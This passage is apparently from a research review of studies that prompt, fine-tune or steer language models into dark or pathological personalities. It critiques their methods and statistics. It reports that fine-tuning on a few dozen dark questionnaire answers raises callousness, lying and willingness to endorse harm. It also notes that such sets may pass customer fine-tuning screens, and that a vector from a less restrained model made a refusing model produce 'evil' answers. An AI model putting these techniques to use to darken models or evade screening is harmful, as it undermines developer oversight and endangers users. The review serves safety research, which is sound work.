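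In other experiments, trait prompts changed models' behavior a great deal. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, prompted models with strings of adjectives describing a Big Five trait, such as "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", then ran standard benchmarks. Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4 on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. It also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prompting for high extraversion lowered the same three models' scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

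The prompt most relevant to clinical traits combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, which roughly correspond to antagonism, disinhibition and negative affectivity. Fitz and colleagues designed it to imitate the Dark Triad and checked the resulting personas with the SD3, a Dark Triad questionnaire. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 26.4 points lower on questions about everyday morality and Llama-3-70B scored 22.0 points lower, while both lost less than 3 points on MMLU. If this holds more widely, a persona could become much worse morally with little loss of capability, and capability tests would not reveal the change.

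These benchmarks only partly measure conduct. Most are multiple-choice tests, and a model playing someone "extremely careless" may choose wrong answers because careless people do. Picking the wrong answer to a moral question is also very different from harming someone. One of the tests, WMDP, measures dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so a lower score is arguably safer. Oddly, low conscientiousness reduced general knowledge scores by itself but hardly did so in the combined prompt. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single style of prompt and that small changes in wording can have large effects.

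A game gives clearer evidence of how a model behaves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round games against five fixed strategies, 100 times each. When the prompt set agreeableness to 1 out of 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even against an opponent that always cooperated.

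Raising agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect than setting it to its lowest value. Against an opponent that always defects, GPT-4o's results were t = 58.6 for the lowest setting and t = 14.5 for the highest, both compared with a prompt giving the model's own measured scores. With 100 games per condition, those are differences of roughly 8.3 and 2.0 standard deviations. Such differences would be implausible in a study of people, and they are this large partly because a model given the same prompt behaves almost identically every time.

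The prompt explains much of the result. At the lowest agreeableness setting, the prompt reproduced in the preprint by Sakai and colleagues describes the model as "strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", so a model that defects is doing roughly what it was asked. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also acted the same way with every opponent at that setting. This weakens the researchers' argument against simple prompt compliance, which is that their models adjusted to the opponent, whereas a model merely matching words would act the same way with everyone.

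The game also provides a small test of whether the models' ordinary self-reports predict their behavior. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 4.27 for agreeableness, but GPT-5 cooperated less than GPT-4o when neither was given a personality prompt, often defecting in the final round. When Sakai and colleagues told each model its own measured scores, cooperation rose. Giving the models their scores should have changed little if the scores already described how they behaved.

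### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies test different things. Han and colleagues' main analysis tests whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behavior, while Fitz, Sakai and their colleagues test whether an instruction changes that behavior. An instruction can change behavior even if the model's default scores don't predict it, so the cooperation results are not evidence that the questionnaire predicts behavior.

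The persona experiments do overlap, and the direction of the change probably matters in them. Han and colleagues pushed models towards agreeableness and self-control, which assistant training already encourages. The largest effects in the other two studies came from pushing against that training. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found the same asymmetry in teams of AI agents: prompts for low agreeableness had large effects, while prompts for high agreeableness had little effect. This is a concern for safety because it suggests that trait prompts make a model worse more easily than they make it better.

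*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) showed with 17 open models that the choice of task matters too. The study used the "Dark Factor", a single trait for pursuing one's own interests at other people's expense, rather than the Dark Triad or the AMPD. In the game, one player proposed splitting €40 either equally or €32 to €8 in the proposer's favour. The other accepted or rejected the offer, and a rejection left both with nothing. Fair proposals fell from 91% to 17% as the prompt went from the least to the most selfish of five levels.

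Responders behaved quite differently. They accepted the unfair offer 69% of the time at the least selfish level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the most selfish level. Yet the share of their justifications that mentioned fairness fell steadily across the five levels, from 89% to 9%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the models' language without a corresponding change in motivation. A simpler possibility is that this choice doesn't distinguish selfish responders from forgiving ones well, because a selfish responder should take €8 rather than nothing and a forgiving one might take it too.

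Some disagreement remains about whether reported traits predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 varied character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore their link to behaviour. A better test would set a trait in one model to several levels above and below its default, then measure the model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour in separate conversations at each level. It would also need tasks on which antagonistic and kind characters should clearly choose differently.

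### Ratings by an observer

Clinicians supplement patients' own accounts by interviewing them and asking their relatives, partly because a manipulative or grandiose person may not admit to being so. *Your LLM, Your Style* distinguishes self-reports, ratings by people who know the person, and direct records of behaviour, and argues that research on language models has rarely used behavioural records.

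In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared self-report with observer ratings. They prompted six models to play five patients from published case studies. Each persona described three situations involving food and then completed the EDE-Q, a standard eating-disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also served as raters. They read only the description, without the persona prompt or the diagnosis, and predicted the patient's answers to the same questionnaire.

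The two measures agreed closely, averaging 5.20 for self-report and 5.15 for the raters, but both were far above the real patients' average of 3.86. The personas exaggerated mild cases most. A patient with a real score of 2.64 was given a score between 4.08 and 5.37 when simulated, depending on the model. Dietary restriction varied from case to case, but nearly every persona expressed close to the maximum concern about weight and shape. Haase and colleagues call this selective stereotyping.

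In a second experiment, a neutral interviewer asked nine questions, and the researchers repeated both measures after every third answer. Self-reported severity rose slightly in four of five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. The raters' scores also rose for the personas played by Gemini and DeepSeek, but fell for those played by GPT 5.4. So the two measures can diverge during a conversation even if they start close together.

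The largest gap appeared in a control condition without a persona. GPT 5.4 scored itself zero in 47 of 50 runs, noting that it has no body. It then wrote a "sample response" about comfort eating and guilt, and the raters scored these descriptions at 1.89 on average. The task asked about leftover pizza and cake, so this result does not mean that GPT 5.4 has a hidden eating disorder. It does show that a model can deny every symptom on a questionnaire and still write text in which a reader finds some. A safety team would want to catch the same discrepancy for callousness or deceit.

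Agreement between the persona and the raters supports the scores less than it seems to. The persona answered the questionnaire with its description in view, and the raters read the same description. They may all share the stereotype that everyone with an eating disorder is obsessed with their weight. The raters also judged what a character said about eating, so nobody observed its behavior.

### What observer-rated clinical traits would need

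Haase and colleagues told the raters to imagine being the patient because no observer version of the EDE-Q exists. That instruction would be a mistake when rating a model's clinical traits, because a rater who imagines how a deceitful persona would answer a question about lying might well answer "never". The items should instead describe things a rater can find in a transcript or a log of actions. The examples below are proposed items that have not been validated as a scale.

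| Facet (domain) | Situation | Conduct to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deceitfulness (antagonism) | An agent reports on work in which one step failed | It claims success although its log shows the failure |
| Manipulativeness (antagonism) | A lonely user wants to end the conversation | It uses guilt or flattery to keep the user talking |
| Callousness (antagonism) | The cheapest plan would injure a third party | It recommends the plan and dismisses the injury |
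| Irresponsibility (disinhibition) | A user assigns three tasks and returns later | It has dropped a task that it promised to do |

Each situation has to give the trait a chance to appear. A model that never reports on failed work has no opportunity to lie about it, so raters need a "not observed" option that does not count as zero. They also need many situations per facet, because a single lie does not show that a model tends to lie.

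Several raters should score each transcript independently, without knowing which model or persona produced it. A common measure of their agreement is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_r² + σ_e²)

Here σ_t² is the variance between transcripts, σ_r² the variance due to some raters being harsher than others, and σ_e² the remaining disagreement. A value of 1 means that all differences in the ratings come from the transcripts. Haase and colleagues' raters reached only 0.14 to 0.43. The personas were all similarly severe, which may have lowered these values by reducing σ_t².

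Averaging helps. The reliability of the mean of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

so three raters with an ICC of 0.43 give a mean with a reliability of 0.69, and three with an ICC of 0.14 give 0.33. Reaching 0.80 would take six raters in the better case and 25 in the worse. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which is doubtful for AI models trained on much the same text.

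AI raters also need checking for bias. In the eating-disorder study, Gemini gave every model's personas the highest average rating and GPT 5.4 gave them the lowest, with a mean difference of 0.43 points. A constant difference like this is easy to correct if every rater scores every transcript. But if one rater scores the old version of a model and another scores the new one, the change of rater would look like a change of persona.

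Favouritism towards a rater's own model would be harder to spot. One test is to compare how far a rater's scores differ from the other two raters' on its own model's transcripts and on the other models' transcripts. In Haase and colleagues' published averages, Gemini was about 0.13 points less severe on its own personas by this measure, GPT 5.4 was 0.07 more severe, and Claude showed no difference. (According to one table in the paper, no rater saw its own model's output, but another table gives scores for those pairings.) These differences are small, though raters might show more favouritism when rating deceit or callousness than when rating an invented patient.

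None of these checks would expose an error that all the AI raters share. Finding such an error would require trained clinicians to rate a sample of the same transcripts, including mild cases, where the simulated patients were least accurate.

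## Can prompting or fine-tuning give a model a dark personality?

A sentence or two of instruction usually gives a model a dark persona, and fine-tuning on as few as 36 questionnaire answers can do the same. Giving it one dark trait without the others is much harder. A model trained to be Machiavellian also becomes psychopathic and rather narcissistic. This evidence comes from the Dark Triad and related scales. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on the AMPD's traits and measured the result with the PID-5.

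### Prompting for one trait at a time

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test. It introduced TRAIT, the scenario benchmark that Popa and colleagues later used to study faking. With GPT-4's help, Lee, Lim and colleagues turned 71 questionnaire statements into 8,000 situations. Two psychological professionals judged whether each of 200 sampled responses expressed the trait, and their judgments matched the intended labels 97.5% of the time. TRAIT scores run from 0 to 100.

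Without a persona prompt, five assistant models averaged 9.3 on the dark traits, compared with 27.0 for four models that had no assistant training. When Lee and colleagues then told four assistants that they were high in a particular trait and explained what it meant, the average scores were 87.3 for Machiavellianism, 85.4 for narcissism and 79.8 for psychopathy. Lee and colleagues suggest that psychopathy is harder to bring out because it is closest to the harms that developers train against.

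That may be right, but the gap is under eight points, and high neuroticism was even harder to elicit, at 72.3. An anxious chatbot isn't dangerous, so a barrier against harm can't be the whole explanation. Assistant training may make it harder for models to play any character that differs too much from a calm, considerate helper. Weaker models probably also lowered the scores. Averaged across the high and low versions of all eight traits, GPT-4 scored 95.2 for matching the prompt, while a small Llama 2 model scored 73.3.

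When GPT-3.5 was prompted, its scores on the three dark traits also correlated with each other, and with low agreeableness, more strongly than people's scores do. Lee and colleagues suspect that the explicit prompts caused this.

### Personas that mention no trait

A persona can also change Dark Triad scores without naming any of the traits. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, gave the SD3 to 12 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They asked each model to answer as a "human" and as 16 other people described only by age, gender or religion. Each model responded to each statement 100 times per persona, which produced more than 540,000 responses. The table shows some of the average scores, on the SD3's scale of 1 to 5.

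| Persona | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | 2.81 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| 54-year-old senior expert | 2.71 | 3.44 | 1.95 |
| 72-year-old pensioner | 2.56 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| Person raised without religion | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.20 |
| Religious Christian | 1.96 | 2.83 | 1.65 |
| Religious Buddhist | 1.95 | 2.38 | 1.56 |
| Religious Sikh | 1.70 | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Real people (published norms) | 3.20 | 2.83 | 2.16 |

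Gender made almost no difference. All six religious personas scored lower than the "human" persona on all three traits, with the Sikh persona 1.1 points lower on Machiavellianism. Kratzke and colleagues think the prompts activate norms, so the word "religious" leads a model to answer as a devout person is supposed to behave. They did not compare the answers with those of real Sikhs or Buddhists, so the study can't show how much the personas differ from the people they represent.

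Only one of the 16 personas, the senior expert, raised any score by more than 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers' threshold for a relevant difference. Its narcissism score rose, and the researchers point out that "senior expert" suggests status as well as age. Its psychopathy score fell, whereas a general tendency to agree would have raised both scores. Dark Triad scores can therefore move separately in a language model, at least when the prompt describes an ordinary person who might plausibly be somewhat vain.

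### Dark characters in moral dilemmas

The traits separate less well when the model is told outright to play a dark character. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a 2026 study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues that compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The essay's writer helped create the Light Triad scale, a questionnaire used in the study that measures three benevolent traits.

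Wubuli and colleagues prompted the models to be high in a dark trait (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism) or a light one, then gave them moral dilemmas. They analysed the choices with the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Someone with no sensitivity to norms would choose the same way whether a moral rule forbade an action or required it.

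Like people with darker traits, the dark personas were less sensitive to norms, but the personas' sensitivity was close to zero, which no real group showed. All four dark traits also produced much the same pattern of choices, even though the researchers had told the models how the traits differ. The light traits also produced choices similar to one another's. According to Beautiful Minds, the researchers concluded that models have "only a preliminary simulation capacity".

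The two failures may be connected. If every dark persona already scores near zero on norm sensitivity, that measure cannot distinguish a narcissist from a psychopath. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because a model prompted to be a deep narcissist is told to play an extreme case, while most people who score fairly high on a questionnaire are not extreme. A fairer test would prompt for moderate levels of each trait.

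The negotiation study by Ferraz and colleagues did use graded levels, though of the single Dark Factor, and could compare its personas with real people who had played the same game. Among people, fair proposals fell from 90% in the least selfish fifth of the scale to 34% at the most selfish end. The models' decline was about a third steeper, and much of it came in one step, from 77% at the second level to 42% at the third. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 behaved in an even more all-or-nothing way, so more capable models may not produce subtler villains. (The paper contradicts itself about whether darker people accept more unfair offers or fewer, so its comparison of responders is less useful.)

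Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *When AI “possesses” personality* that prompts could set different levels of good and evil traits in GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0, and that these levels changed the models' moral judgements. They used their own scheme of good and evil personality rather than the Dark Triad. In both the models and a sample of 370 people, the good traits, especially conscientiousness and integrity, mattered more than the evil ones. A developer who looks only for signs of malice might therefore miss a persona that mainly lacks conscientiousness or integrity.

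### A human profile to compare with

Fine-tuning should make a dark persona last beyond a single prompt. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt at this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately make harmful to study it. The team first profiled dark traits in people, then trained dark models and checked whether the models showed the same profile.

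In the first study, 318 people completed the SD3, an empathy questionnaire, and several behavioural tasks. One task presented moral dilemmas in which participants decided whether to carry out a harmful action. The harm would bring about a greater good in ten "incongruent" dilemmas but not in ten "congruent" ones, where both rule-following and concern for outcomes counted against it. In a deception task, participants could earn money at another player's expense by sending that player a false message. Other tasks involved gambling, pumping up a virtual balloon that could burst, and seizing control of a computer network.

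The researchers then used a regression method called LASSO to find which measures predicted each trait. LASSO chooses coefficients β that minimise

(1/2n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

where n is the number of people, y is a person's actual score and ŷ the predicted one. The second term penalises large coefficients, which removes weak predictors by setting theirs to zero. The researchers had complete data from 277 people and judged each model by its cross-validated R², which tests predictions on people whom the model was not fitted to:

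R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average score. A perfect model gets 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for everybody gets 0.

Psychopathy had the highest R², at 0.54, but the predictors were two empathy scores, age and gender, and none of the behavioural tasks contributed. Machiavellianism had an R² of 0.26, and people who endorsed more harm in incongruent dilemmas tended to score higher on it. For narcissism the R² was −0.09, so the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average. The narcissism model gave positive coefficients to lying and to cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel), but it is a poor standard for judging whether an AI behaves like a narcissist because it cannot predict narcissism.

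Lulla and colleagues also describe "affective dissonance" (feeling the wrong emotion about other people's suffering, such as pleasure) as the central deficit that connects the three traits. Confusingly, a lower score in this paper means more of that pleasure and is therefore darker. In their own network analysis, however, affective resonance (sharing and caring about others' feelings) was the most central measure, with a strength of 1.21, followed by psychopathy at 1.07 and affective dissonance at 1.00. Low empathy of some kind clearly goes with dark traits in this sample, but the analysis does not identify affective dissonance as the central deficit.

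### Training on questionnaire answers

In the second study, the researchers fine-tuned seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example paired a statement from an established personality questionnaire with the most extreme answer in the dark direction. The training sets had 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, and a combined set had about 140. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", because otherwise a model might have learned the task just by agreeing with everything.

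They also trained "light" versions on the same statements with the opposite answers. This gave them four dark and four light versions of each of the seven models, 56 variants in all, and they ran the tests five times on each.

All the dark variants scored much higher on the SD3 than the original models. The changes in the table are differences between the published averages.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
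|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

The light variants averaged 1.89 across the three traits. Lulla and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 2.73, but that is the baseline for Machiavellianism alone. The three baselines in the table average 2.51, so the fall was probably about 0.6 points rather than 0.8. The light variants are still the best control in the experiment because they were trained on the same statements in the same format as the dark variants. The rise in the dark variants' scores must therefore have come from the answers and not merely from training on a questionnaire.

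A new habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the rise either. It would have raised Machiavellianism the most, because that is the only SD3 scale without reverse-keyed statements, but psychopathy rose more in every row.

### Did the training target one trait?

Only psychopathy training had its largest effect on the trait it targeted. Machiavellianism training raised psychopathy by 1.70 points, more than psychopathy training did, and raised Machiavellianism by 1.49. Narcissism training raised psychopathy by 1.20 points and narcissism by 1.04.

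Part of the reason is that psychopathy started lowest, so it had the most room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to the top of the scale, Machiavellian training raised Machiavellianism by 66% and psychopathy by 60%, so the intended trait rose most. But narcissism training still raised Machiavellianism (48%) more than narcissism (44%), and psychopathy training raised Machiavellianism (54%) more than psychopathy (50%).

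Another way to look for a specific effect is to allow for two general patterns in the table: some kinds of training had bigger effects overall, and some traits rose more whatever the training. If those two patterns were all that mattered, the expected change in a cell would be

row average + column average − overall average

Leaving out the combined training, the expected effect of narcissism training on narcissism is 1.11 + 0.93 − 1.21, or about 0.8 points. The actual change was 1.04, so training on narcissism added roughly 0.2 points to narcissism beyond the general effect. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for Machiavellianism and 0.04 for psychopathy. These figures are much smaller than the general rise of 1.2 points.

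Lulla and colleagues describe the profiles as "trait-specific", but the SD3 results hardly support this. The researchers point out that in people, too, Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlate more closely with each other than either does with narcissism. A realistic Machiavellian would therefore probably score fairly high on psychopathy. But for studying one trait at a time, the Machiavellian and psychopathic variants are nearly the same model organism.

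The results also help to interpret the earlier finding that prompts had trouble eliciting psychopathy. Lulla and colleagues found that psychopathy changed the most, and they speculate that safety training suppresses the trait without removing it, so that a small intervention releases it. This large change is compatible with the earlier resistance, because a trait that starts very low can rise the most and still finish below another. The psychopathy-trained variants still ended up lower on psychopathy (3.58) than on Machiavellianism (3.96).

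OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements, so the researchers had to drop them for the GPT models. Yet the shorter Machiavellianism set, made up mostly of cynical opinions about people and power, increased psychopathy scores more than the psychopathy set did. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models may check training examples one at a time for violent or criminal content and still miss examples that together darken the model's persona.

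### Empathy, harm and lying

On the empathy questionnaire, the original models scored 4.64 out of 5 for affective dissonance, where a higher score is healthier. The average fell to 2.39 after Machiavellian training, 2.89 after psychopathy training and 3.17 after narcissism training. Machiavellian training therefore lowered the score more than psychopathy training did, whereas in people psychopathy had the strongest link with affective dissonance, with a coefficient of −0.31 compared with −0.20 for Machiavellianism.

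Cognitive empathy rose from 3.62 to 4.16 after narcissism training and changed much less after the other two. A manipulator who understands other people's feelings without caring about them would have this profile, and Lulla and colleagues note that narcissism was associated with higher cognitive empathy in their human sample. But both scores are self-reports, and a narcissistic persona would naturally claim to be good at reading people.

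The moral dilemmas are closer to conduct. The researchers took their design from a method by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, which separates concern for outcomes (U) from reluctance to do harm (D):

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

The original models, for example, rejected harm in 77.7% of congruent dilemmas and 50.4% of incongruent ones. This gives U = 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.27 and D = 0.504 / 0.727 = 0.69. Applying the formulas to the averages for all the variants gives only approximate values, but they are still informative.

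| Training | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Dark training greatly reduced the models' reluctance to do harm and did not increase their concern for outcomes. Lulla and colleagues interpret the Machiavellian variants as showing "strategic moral flexibility", like people who will do harm for a useful end. That interpretation doesn't fit the congruent dilemmas, where harm served no greater good and those variants still endorsed it 54% of the time. In people, Machiavellianism was linked to endorsing harm in incongruent dilemmas, where harm does serve a greater good, but barely in congruent ones. All four kinds of dark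 training raised the models' endorsement of harm in incongruent dilemmas to about 70%.

Some of the increase could come from the model becoming more willing to say yes, because endorsing harm always meant accepting the proposed action. The balanced training answers make this less likely, but testing the model on dilemmas where the harmful choice is sometimes "no" would settle the question.

The effects on lying were smaller. Out of three chances to tell a profitable lie, the original models lied 1.03 times on average. This rose to 1.62 after narcissism training, 1.53 after psychopathy training and 1.43 after Machiavellian training. In another three trials, the models could help the other player by telling the truth while giving up little or nothing. The average number of honest answers fell from 2.41 to 1.81 after narcissism training, and fell less in the other variants. Lulla and colleagues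 say the high rate of lying in the narcissistic variants mirrors the human results. But the link between narcissism and lying in humans comes from the regression with an R² of −0.09, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

### How lasting and how general is the persona?

Lulla and colleagues take the higher SD3 scores as evidence of real generalisation because the SD3 shares no statements with the training data. But the two often cover the same subjects. Both the narcissism training set and the SD3, for instance, include items about embarrassment at compliments and being the centre of attention. A model could transfer its answers from one to the other without any broad change of character. The dilemmas and lies are more convincing evidence because they look less like the training examples. Even so, the researchers' comparison with emergent misalignment is loose, since their training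 data described dark traits directly, whereas insecure code does not mention personality.

The training also included an instruction telling the model that it was a research model that simulates personality profiles for psychological study. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to play a role on request, and the paper does not make clear whether they received the same instruction during the tests. It also lacks a comparison with the original models, tested after being told to act as Machiavellians but without any fine-tuning. If their scores had been similar, the 36 training examples would have done little more than make the persona permanent.

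The scores also varied widely around the averages. After psychopathy training, the psychopathy score had a standard deviation of 1.27 on a five-point scale, compared with roughly 0.3 for the original models' overall scores, so some variants must have changed dramatically and others hardly at all. The significance tests apparently count repeated runs of the same variant as separate observations, so the very small p-values are weak evidence that an eighth base model would respond in the same way. All seven base models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them.

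A more basic limit is that nobody held a conversation with these models. In every test, the model gave a number or chose between two options in a single turn. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the variants had adapted so strongly to short answers that they followed other instructions poorly. In conversation, the Machiavellian variant might have been a smooth manipulator, an ordinary assistant, or a model that could only state how strongly it agreed. The first would be a dark persona in the full sense, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the other two. Training on several hundred varied dialogues, with a questionnaire held back for testing, would give a better answer.

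Researchers who fine-tune a commercial model through its developer's service also can't see what has changed inside the network. Lulla and colleagues recommend steering internal features as a next step, and *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) does this for Dark Triad traits in Llama 3.3 70B.

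## Can pathological traits be turned up inside the network?

Researchers can make a language model answer more callously, suspiciously or exploitatively by steering its activations. Steering has worked for several traits in small and medium-sized models, but studies disagree about whether it works better than simply instructing the model. No study appears to have steered a model along the AMPD's five domains. The closest study steers towards the ten older disorder categories, and another steers Dark Triad traits.

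### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network uses those numbers to compute changes that it adds to them. After the last layer, the numbers determine which token is likely to come next. Steering changes the numbers at one or more layers.

The steering vector, as before, is the average activation for answers that show a trait minus the average for answers that don't. For a set of callous answers, D⁺, and a set of considerate ones, D⁻, the formula is

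v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

Here h(x) is the activation for answer x at the chosen layer. The researcher then steers by adding αv, where α is the strength.

Real models have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose the list had only three. If the activations average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for the callous answers and (0.8, 0.5, 1.4) for the considerate ones, then v is (1.2, 0, −0.4). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1.0, 3.0, 2.0) becomes (1.6, 3.0, 1.8). The second number doesn't change because its average was the same in both sets.

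*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a widely used version of this method. It averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts, instead of using a single pair as earlier work had, so the quirks of any one pair largely cancel out. It then adds the resulting vector at every token after the prompt.

Averaging can't remove a difference that is consistent across the whole set. If the callous answers are also shorter and ruder than the considerate ones, v will include shortness and rudeness. One safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length, because an effect that also appears with that vector can't be attributed to callousness. Neither of the two main studies below reports this check.

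### Strength and side effects

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including the Dark Triad traits, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the trait became more visible, then less visible, while the text steadily lost coherence and relevance. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. The steering average seems to include runs at excessive strengths, so a well-chosen strength would probably do better.

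Steering slightly outperformed prompting on harmful behaviours as a group (71.3 against 69.4), but it did worse on psychopathy. One of the biggest gains, over 60 points, was for hallucination, or inventing facts. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because an AI judge could easily mistake rambling, off-topic text for invented facts.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, got better results by raising the steering strength only until the text stopped being fluent. On Big Five traits, their steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining steering with prompting beat either method alone in 13 of the 14. In a demonstration, they added a sadism vector while a model was partway through a short essay about *Finding Nemo*, and the model began describing the worried father fish as relishing the suffering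 of others.

By contrast, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode its Big Five vectors. Blas and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated steering because they tested too few steering strengths, which may explain some of the conflict between results.

How much steering can raise a trait also depends on the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy rose most, while traits the models already showed, such as patience, barely moved. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's trained defaults. The pattern is partly due to their scale, which stops at 100, so a trait that starts at 95 has almost no room to rise. But the result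 shows that steering can still bring out many unwanted traits after assistant training. The gpt-oss model refused to write the "evil" answers needed to compute a vector, yet a vector taken from a less restrained version of the model made it produce evil answers.

Adding vectors together is less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, both traits fell by more than 20 points in 40 of 171 pairs. Two full-strength vectors usually make a larger total push than one, so some of these drops may have come from steering the model too hard. Either way, a researcher can't assume that adding vectors for impulsivity, hostility and anxiousness will produce a borderline persona.

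### Steering towards ten personality disorders

Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2026) came closest to the clinical models in *PersonalityDBench*. They collected the posts of 155 Reddit users who reported a professional diagnosis of at least one of the ten DSM personality disorders. Two mental health researchers labelled about 12,000 posts with HiTOP traits such as callousness and withdrawal. They also recorded which diagnostic criteria each user's posts showed. The trait profiles largely matched HiTOP's predictions. Antisocial users, for example, combined antagonism with disinhibition.

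The two researchers discussed and labelled each case together, so there is no figure for how well independent raters would agree. They also coded both the traits and the diagnostic criteria, so their expectations about a disorder could have influenced both. The users chose what to post and whether to mention a diagnosis. Someone who discusses their narcissism in a forum for narcissists is probably more self-aware than most narcissists.

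For the steering experiment, Ravenda and colleagues assembled 1,388 questions on everyday topics such as parties and family. For each question, a language model used relevant posts to write one answer per disorder, plus a neutral answer based on a casual conversation forum. The researchers then evened out the style of the answers. The vector for each disorder was the average activation for its answers minus the average for the neutral ones. They added this vector at half strength (α = 0.5) to four neighbouring layers in the middle of each model.

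They tested two versions of Llama, one of Mistral and one of Qwen, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each disorder, the models answered 100 multiple-choice questions as "Dave, a 35-year-old man". One question was about how Dave reacts when someone else achieves a big goal. Llama 3.1 8B's answer described him as "genuinely thrilled to see others succeed" without steering, and as "filled with anger towards their success" with the narcissistic vector.

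The researchers also tested the steered Llama 3.2 3B in conversation. Another model asked it 25 questions, and a mental health expert then named up to three disorders that "Dave" might have. The researchers held ten conversations per disorder and counted one as a success if the expert named the intended disorder.

| Disorder | Users whose posts met the diagnostic threshold | Multiple-choice test | Conversation |
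|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic | Over 75% | Hard to elicit | Almost always recognised |
| Antisocial | Over 75% | Hard to elicit, especially in Mistral | Often recognised |
| Obsessive-compulsive | Not given | Easier | Not singled out |
| Paranoid | Under 30% | Easier | Often recognised |
| Dependent | Under 30% | Easier | Almost always recognised |
| Schizoid | Over 75% | Not singled out | Hardest to recognise |

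Ravenda and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses antisocial and narcissistic answers. That is plausible, but the paranoid and dependent results also need explaining. These profiles were easy to elicit even though the users' posts contained little evidence of the disorders and only about a dozen users reported each disorder. The "paranoid" sample answer about parties describes panic attacks after an assault and contains no mistrust.

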